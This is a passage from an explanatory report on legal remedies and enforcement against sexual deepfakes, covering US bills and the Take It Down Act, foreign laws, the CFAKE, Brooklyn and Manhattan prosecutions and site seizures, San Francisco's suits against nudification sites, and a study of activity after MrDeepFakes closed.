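The sponsors also added an appeal process, which the Take It Down Act lacks. As the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains, a user could contest a removal, and the platform would restore the material unless the complainant sued within 14 days. A user who made a knowingly false challenge would owe at least $25,000, and PolicyRisk lists the same minimum for a false complaint. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, still objects. *Tell Congress*, which Trendacosta (2026) wrote for the group, calls the bill another layer of internet censorship that misses the real privacy harms. The objection is stronger here than against the DEFIANCE bill, because a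 replica can be a harmless impression or a joke, and a platform would have to judge which exemption applies.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill on 18 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Blackburn tried to pass it on the Senate floor on 30 September, but Cruz, the sponsor of the Take It Down Act, alone blocked it, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). It has not become law, and it too will expire with this Congress unless it passes first. If it passes, it will override future state laws on replicas but keep existing ones, according to S&P Global, so states that have not yet acted could no longer write stronger rules.

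### One picture, three women

Suppose a man in the United States takes professional portraits of a singer, a member of parliament and a nurse. He turns each into an equally realistic nude and posts all three on a public forum, without a label or caption. He earns nothing, and all three women find out and are distressed. The member of parliament can be from any country, because the women's legal claims don't generally depend on citizenship.

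| Route | Singer | Member of parliament | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defamation | Must prove he knew it was false | Must prove he knew it was false | Usually has to prove only carelessness |
| Copyright | Photographer's claim | Photographer's claim | Photographer's claim |
| Right of publicity | Weak, since he sold nothing | Weak, since he sold nothing | Weak, since he sold nothing |
| 2022 federal right to sue | Unsettled for deepfakes | Unsettled for deepfakes | Unsettled for deepfakes |
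| State law on sexual deepfakes | Depends on the state | Depends on the state | Depends on the state |
| Federal prosecution | Possible | Possible, but he may plead public concern | Possible |
| Removal in 48 hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DEFIANCE bill, if passed | $150,000 or her losses | $150,000 or her losses | $150,000 or her losses |

On these facts, the three women are in nearly the same legal position. The man made the pictures himself, so even the stricter defamation rule is easy to meet, as long as viewers thought they were real.

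Small changes to the facts would affect the three women's claims. If the man uses the pictures to advertise a nudification site, all three may have a publicity claim, but the singer's is worth far more. If he adds a slogan about a vote in parliament, only the politician faces a serious argument about public concern. If he started from a selfie, the woman who took it, most likely the nurse, may have a copyright claim. A label saying "AI" would probably defeat all three defamation claims. If he had put the women in bikinis instead, none of them could use the Take It Down Act.

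### Britain, the European Union, Denmark and India

England and Wales go further than American federal law because making the image is a crime there even if nobody shares it. The Online Safety Act 2023 made it an offence to share an intimate deepfake without consent. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added offences of creating one and of asking someone else to do so, and ministers brought these into force in February 2026, soon after the Grok surge. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the maker wanted to cause distress. The law has no public-concern test, though a defendant can argue that he had a reasonable excuse. English defamation law is also easier for public figures to use. They must show serious harm to their reputation, but they don't have to prove what the publisher knew.

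English law has no general right of publicity. A celebrity can sue over a false endorsement if it misleads customers and damages the goodwill attached to her name, which again helps people whose names have commercial value. Jess Asato's case against xAI relies instead on privacy and data protection law, which people can use even if they have never endorsed anything.

The European Union's newest rule, an amendment to its AI Act, bans nudification apps and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. It began to apply on 2 December 2026. Companies that break the Act's prohibitions risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban protects famous and unknown women equally if authorities enforce it, but it doesn't entitle someone whose picture is already online to damages. A separate directive gives member states until June 2027 to make it a crime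 to publish sexually explicit deepfakes that are likely to cause serious harm.

Denmark's government proposed amending copyright law in 2025 to let anyone object when others share a realistic imitation of their face, body or voice. The protection would last until 50 years after death, with exceptions for parody and satire. Unlike the California right, it wouldn't depend on advertising or sales, so it would cover a teacher as well as a film star. The bill's target start date was 31 March 2026, but that doesn't confirm that the law is in force.

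India has no statute on personality rights, so judges have developed protection case by case, mostly for film stars. In 2023 the Delhi High Court barred several websites and unknown defendants from using the actor Anil Kapoor's name, image and voice, including in AI-made material. In 2025 it granted a similar order to Aishwarya Rai Bachchan, whose complaint included fabricated intimate pictures. These orders can be fast and broad, and often require platforms to take down listed pages. But they are usually interim, issued before a full trial, and each protects only the person who went to court. A February 2026 rule may be more useful to people who can't go to court. It gives platforms two hours to remove intimate images, including fakes, after the person shown complains.

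## What prosecutions and site closures have achieved

In May 2026, a year after the Take It Down Act became law, American prosecutors began using it against people who publish celebrity deepfakes. By mid-September, federal prosecutors had charged two men, and federal and Manhattan prosecutors had together seized 14 domain names. These actions took hundreds of thousands of images offline, at least for a time. It is much less clear that they reduced the abuse, and the best study of an earlier closure found no fall in activity on other sites.

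### Two arrests in the Brooklyn case

In May 2026 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York, in Brooklyn, charged a 51-year-old man from New Jersey and a 20-year-old from Texas in separate cases. The office alleges in *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* that they posted thousands of sexual images and videos of real people, including actresses, singers and political figures.

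| | New Jersey man | Texas man |
|---|---|---|
| Albums | At least 360 | About 113 |
| Women depicted | About 90 | About 50 |
| Views | Millions | Nearly a million |

Both counts start on 19 May 2025, when the Act made such publication a crime, so they exclude anything the men posted earlier. The Texas man's albums allegedly showed ordinary pictures of women that changed into nude or sexual ones. He is also accused of posting hundreds of images of people who are not public figures, and prosecutors say the victims included acquaintances of the defendants. A case about celebrities can therefore also help private women if the same man targeted both.

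Each man faces up to two years in prison. The charges are allegations, and neither man seems to have entered a plea or gone to trial yet. If either case goes to trial, a court could have to decide what the Act's exception for matters of public concern covers, because some of the images show elected officials.

### CFAKE and the Paris case

CFAKE was much older and larger. The Parquet de Paris (2026), the city's public prosecutor, dates the site to 2007, ten years before the first deepfakes on Reddit, so people must have made its early pictures by hand. By June 2026 it held more than 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people, with 200,000 user accounts and nearly 4 million views a month. Users were adding about 50 items a day, compared with an average of about 44 a day since 2007. AI therefore does not seem to have greatly increased the number of uploads to the site, though it may have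 made them more realistic.

The women on CFAKE included heads of state, first ladies, athletes and television presenters, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey (*United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*). Visitors could browse by tags such as "rape" and "degradation". TechSpot reports that in the site's terms, the operators invited any upset celebrity to contact them, then asked why she felt disadvantaged when "practically every female celebrity in the world" was on the site too.

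Italian police told American investigators about CFAKE.com. The Americans seized a server in the United States, found signs that a Frenchman ran the site, and sent their evidence to Paris on 5 May. French gendarmes arrested a 47-year-old IT worker in Nice on 10 June. Within two days, American authorities seized the CFAKE.com domain and a related one, SOCFAKE.com. These were the first domains they had seized under the Act.

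The three countries shared evidence through the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty that lets investigators ask another country to preserve computer data before a suspect can delete it, and then to hand it over. The Council of Europe says in *United States, Italy and France* that the treaty made the seizures and the arrest possible. The Council created the treaty and has an interest in promoting it, but the sequence of events supports the claim.

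A domain name is only a site's address. When authorities seize one, visitors see a police notice instead of the site, but the files may survive on a server and the operator can register another address. An American court could redirect CFAKE's address, although the suspect lived in France, because an American company manages all addresses ending in .com. Investigators also had a server and a suspect, so CFAKE would be harder to reopen than a site that had lost only its address.

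To get the seizure warrant, investigators had to show probable cause, a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. TechSpot reports that in February they had interviewed one victim, who said the images had caused her psychological harm. The Act requires either harm or an intent to cause it, so her statement helped remove images of thousands of other people from the site.

Paris prosecutors charged the suspect with running an online platform that enabled illegal transactions, which carries up to seven years in prison and a €500,000 fine. They also charged him with complicity in distributing sexual deepfakes, which carries up to three years and €75,000 when the distribution is online. Investigators seized €48,521 in cryptocurrency, which they describe as advertising income from the site. Prosecutors asked the court to hold him in custody and scheduled his trial for 7 July 2026,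 but no verdict seems to be public.

### A 15-year sentence and 12 more sites

In September, James Strahler received the first sentence under the Take It Down Act, 15 years for crimes that included real and AI-made sexual images and threats of violence against numerous people (Cole, 2026, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). That is far more than the two years each Brooklyn defendant faces, so it must reflect other offences or several counts. It is therefore a poor guide to the sentence someone who only posts fakes of actresses should expect.

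On 14 September Manhattan's District Attorney, Alvin Bragg, announced that his office had seized the domains of 12 sites with sexual deepfakes of about 1,200 people. *Manhattan D.A.'s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (2026) describes the victims as overwhelmingly women and mostly public figures, including actors, politicians, athletes and influencers. The office called this the largest known seizure of AI-made celebrity deepfake sites. It may be the largest by number of sites, but CFAKE alone depicted more than ten times as many people.

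Lane (2026) reports in *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites* that the case began with a single complaint from a woman who found images of herself on one of the sites. Bragg relied on a state law against distributing intimate images, a misdemeanour punishable by up to a year in jail. He had charged nobody when he announced the seizures and declined to say whether he would.

Bragg told reporters that he wanted to target "the infrastructure of crime", starting with the people who host the material. This makes sense when posters are anonymous, because one seizure can affect hundreds of them. But operators who keep their files and face no charges can start again. Bragg's office plans to watch for the sites at new addresses, and he acknowledged that many other sites were still running.

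*Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites* (Greig, 2026) reports that Bragg's office had also spoken to victims who didn't know anything could be done about such sites. If so, the publicity may bring in complaints that lead to further seizures. Those complaints need not come from celebrities, since some of the other cases he described involved abusive partners who threatened to release deepfakes.

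### San Francisco's suits against nudification sites

In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the owners of the 16 most-visited nudification sites under California's unfair competition law, alleging violations of state and federal laws on deepfake pornography and child sexual abuse material. Chiu told Mantzarlis (2026, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*) that victims can seldom sue a site themselves because it is almost impossible to tell which one made a picture. The city can sue over what a site offers, without linking the site to a particular image.

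The city needed until March 2025 to identify several of the owners and add them to the suit. The first judgment came two months later, when a company called Briver agreed never to run such a site again and to pay $100,000 (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography*, 2025). A site charging $0.31 an image, the average price Gibson and colleagues found, would earn that from about 320,000 images. The money went to the city, and the City Attorney's announcement mentions no payment to victims.

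By February 2026 the suit covered 22 sites. The city had formally notified eight defendants and was still trying to notify another. Two of the eight had settled, and Chiu expected default judgments against at least three more because they had not responded. A default judgment may be hard to collect from a company abroad, but it can help persuade the businesses that register a site's address to cut the site off. Some of these businesses had already cooperated voluntarily.

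Chiu said that 11 sites had shut down, one more than eight months earlier, but only "at least in California", so some may still work elsewhere. ISD found 181 nudification sites in spring 2026, so 11 is a small share, although the city chose the busiest ones. Neither source gives traffic figures for the remaining sites after the closures, so it is unclear whether customers switched to them.

Companies can sue too. Greig reports that Microsoft took legal action in 2025 against six developers, accusing them of using its AI service to make sexual images of celebrities and other explicit content. This kind of suit doesn't affect people who use downloaded models.

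### What happened after MrDeepFakes closed

When a site closes, its users may move to other sites. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro examined what happened on three other sites after the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025 and MrDeepFakes announced its closure on 5 May. The researchers treated the two events as one shock because they came so close together.

The researchers collected posts from 1 November 2024 to 30 September 2025, including 23 weeks after the shock. Website A, which they don't name to avoid sending it visitors, is a pornography forum with 2.7 million registered users. Its deepfake section allows deepfakes only of adults who are well known enough to meet its rules. Website B, also unnamed, lets users upload sexual pictures and label them by category. On the third site, 4chan, they studied the adult request board.

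The researchers used sections of the same site that contain other kinds of pornography to estimate what would have happened without the shock. This method is called a synthetic control. Comparing activity before and after the shock would not have been enough, because activity might have risen or fallen anyway. The numbers below are invented.

| Posts per week | Section X | Section Y | Average of X and Y | Deepfake section |
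|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shock | 80 | 120 | 100 | 100 |
| After the shock | 90 | 130 | 110 | 150 |

Before the shock, the average of X and Y matches the deepfake section. Afterwards the average rises to 110 posts a week, which is the estimate for the deepfake section without the shock. The section actually gets 150, so the estimated effect is 40 extra posts a week. In the real study, software weighted the comparison sections so that their weighted average followed the deepfake section as closely as possible week by week.

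The researchers then repeated the calculation for each comparison section, as if the shock had affected that one instead. If many of these sections also differ from their estimates after the shock, the shock may not have caused the gap in the deepfake section. The last column ranks each section by how much worse its estimate fitted after the shock than before.

| Section | Measure | Weekly gap | Rank |
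|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

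The result for Website A matters most for celebrities because the site's rules exclude people who aren't well known. Its deepfake section averaged roughly 1,500 posts a week over the study, so 737 extra posts is a large increase. MrDeepFakes had averaged about 130 posts a week over its lifetime. Website A alone therefore gained more posts than the closure removed, although many of its posts were pictures or links, while MrDeepFakes mainly hosted videos.

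The researchers read 1,000 randomly chosen thread-opening posts on 4chan and found that 86.1% asked for sexual deepfakes. Most of the targets seemed to be private people, such as girlfriends, wives, coworkers and classmates. The largest increase in the table therefore mainly concerns people who had never been allowed as targets on MrDeepFakes.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the abuse persisted and that activity spread to other sites. They compare this with 2018, when Congress passed two laws against online sex trafficking and two large sex-advertising sites closed. Within months, advertisements and visitors had increased on foreign sites. But they also cite research in which banning a community reduced activity and toxic posts on the platform that banned it, so closures don't always fail.

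### What the study cannot separate

The study can't separate the effect of the Act from that of the closure, and other things changed in the same months. In mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote, posts on Website A began to rise faster than the estimate. Britain's deadline for sites to assess their risks under the Online Safety Act fell on 16 March. When the researchers used that date as the start of the shock, the gap between actual and estimated posts was 763 a week, slightly larger than with the original start date.

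They suggest that users may have followed the news and moved early. That is possible, but the closure of MrDeepFakes can't have caused an increase that began seven weeks before it. Whatever caused the early rise may also have caused much of the later one.

Better AI tools are an obvious alternative explanation. If a new generator made deepfakes easier to produce, the deepfake section would grow, but the comparison sections would barely change because they contain mostly ordinary pornography. The method would then attribute that growth to the shock. Civitai also banned models of real people in May 2025, which may have sent some of its users to other sites.

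The evidence from the other two sites is weaker. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April and came back three days before the vote, so some of the change may come from users returning at different speeds. 4chan also ranked first out of ten, which would happen by chance one time in ten. On Website B, the "AI-generated" label covers invented people as well as real ones. The "Fakes" label, for pictures altered to look like somebody else, showed no clear change. Posts labelled "Celebrities" fell below the estimate, but normal variation could explain the drop, and uploaders may just have avoided the label.

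The researchers also did not follow individual users, so they can't tell people who left MrDeepFakes from complete newcomers. Website A gained about 111 extra active contributors a week, or roughly 2,560 over 23 weeks, but only 1,880 people had ever posted videos on MrDeepFakes by late 2023. Even if all of them had moved to Website A, they would not account for the whole increase unless many were counted more than once, since the study treated anyone returning after two months as newly active. Some of the remaining contributors may have been MrDeepFakes viewers who had never posted there.

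The study therefore gives good evidence that the Act and the closure did not produce a lasting fall on these sites, but much weaker evidence that they caused an increase. Without the Act and the closure, better tools might have led to faster growth.

The data end in September 2025, before the Brooklyn arrests, the domain seizures and the 48-hour removal duty, so they also can't show whether the 2026 prosecutions worked. An arrest might frighten users more than a new law or a site's closure did. The same method could test this around the CFAKE and Manhattan seizures. Ideally, the comparison would be AI-made pictures of invented people, since better tools would affect those too.

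### Views, searches, deterrence and redress

A closure could help even if people post as many images as before, because if the images move to a less popular site, fewer people see them and the women depicted are less likely to be recognised or harassed. Prosecutors reported that CFAKE had 4 million monthly views before the seizure, but nobody seems to have measured how many of those moved to other sites. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro counted posts and contributors, not views.

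The history of r/deepfakes suggests that closing a forum can at least gain time. Two to three years after the closure, the forum on MrDeepFakes was still far less active than r/deepfakes had been. Some users may have moved to other sites, but fewer people probably saw the videos in the meantime.

A seizure can also make images harder to find, because links to the old address stop working and a replacement site has to build up its search ranking again. Researchers could easily test this by repeating Genevieve Oh's Google searches for public figures before and after a seizure, but no one has published such a comparison for the 2026 cases. Seizures are less likely to work on a site like Website A, which has several copies at different addresses, keeps changing the companies it relies on and seems to run from Belize.

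Deterrence depends partly on the chance of getting caught, which is still tiny. Nearly 11,000 people posted in Website A's deepfake section during the study. If prosecutors charged 20 of them a year, each would have less than a 0.2% chance of being charged that year. New contributors kept arriving after Congress passed the Act, which suggests that the threat of prosecution alone did not deter many people. No study has yet measured whether the arrests deterred more. If a server like CFAKE's contains records that identify uploaders, prosecutors could charge them as well as the operator, which might help deter others.

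Redress for the women depicted has received the least study. None of the announcements mentions a payment to a victim. A conviction in Brooklyn would lead to payments, because the Act requires offenders to compensate the people they harm. For now, the main benefit is that the images are gone from the seized sites. This helps women who never complained or knew the images were there, and it helped a little-known newscaster on CFAKE as much as a film star.

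That benefit lasts only if the images don't return. Researchers could take a sample of the women on a seized site, with their permission, and search for the same images six months later, but nobody has published such a follow-up. Removal requests to other sites get very different results. Website A appears to ignore all requests, while Website B generally complies and lists more than 700 people and companies whose material it won't host. On 4chan, a thread usually disappears within days, often before anyone could process a request.

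Women who are not public figures probably benefit least from the seizure of celebrity deepfake sites. Those sites advertise openly and name celebrities on their pages, so victims and investigators can find them. But a request for a fake of a classmate may disappear before she or the police know about it. San Francisco's approach of closing nudification sites is more useful to her because it can prevent the image from being made.
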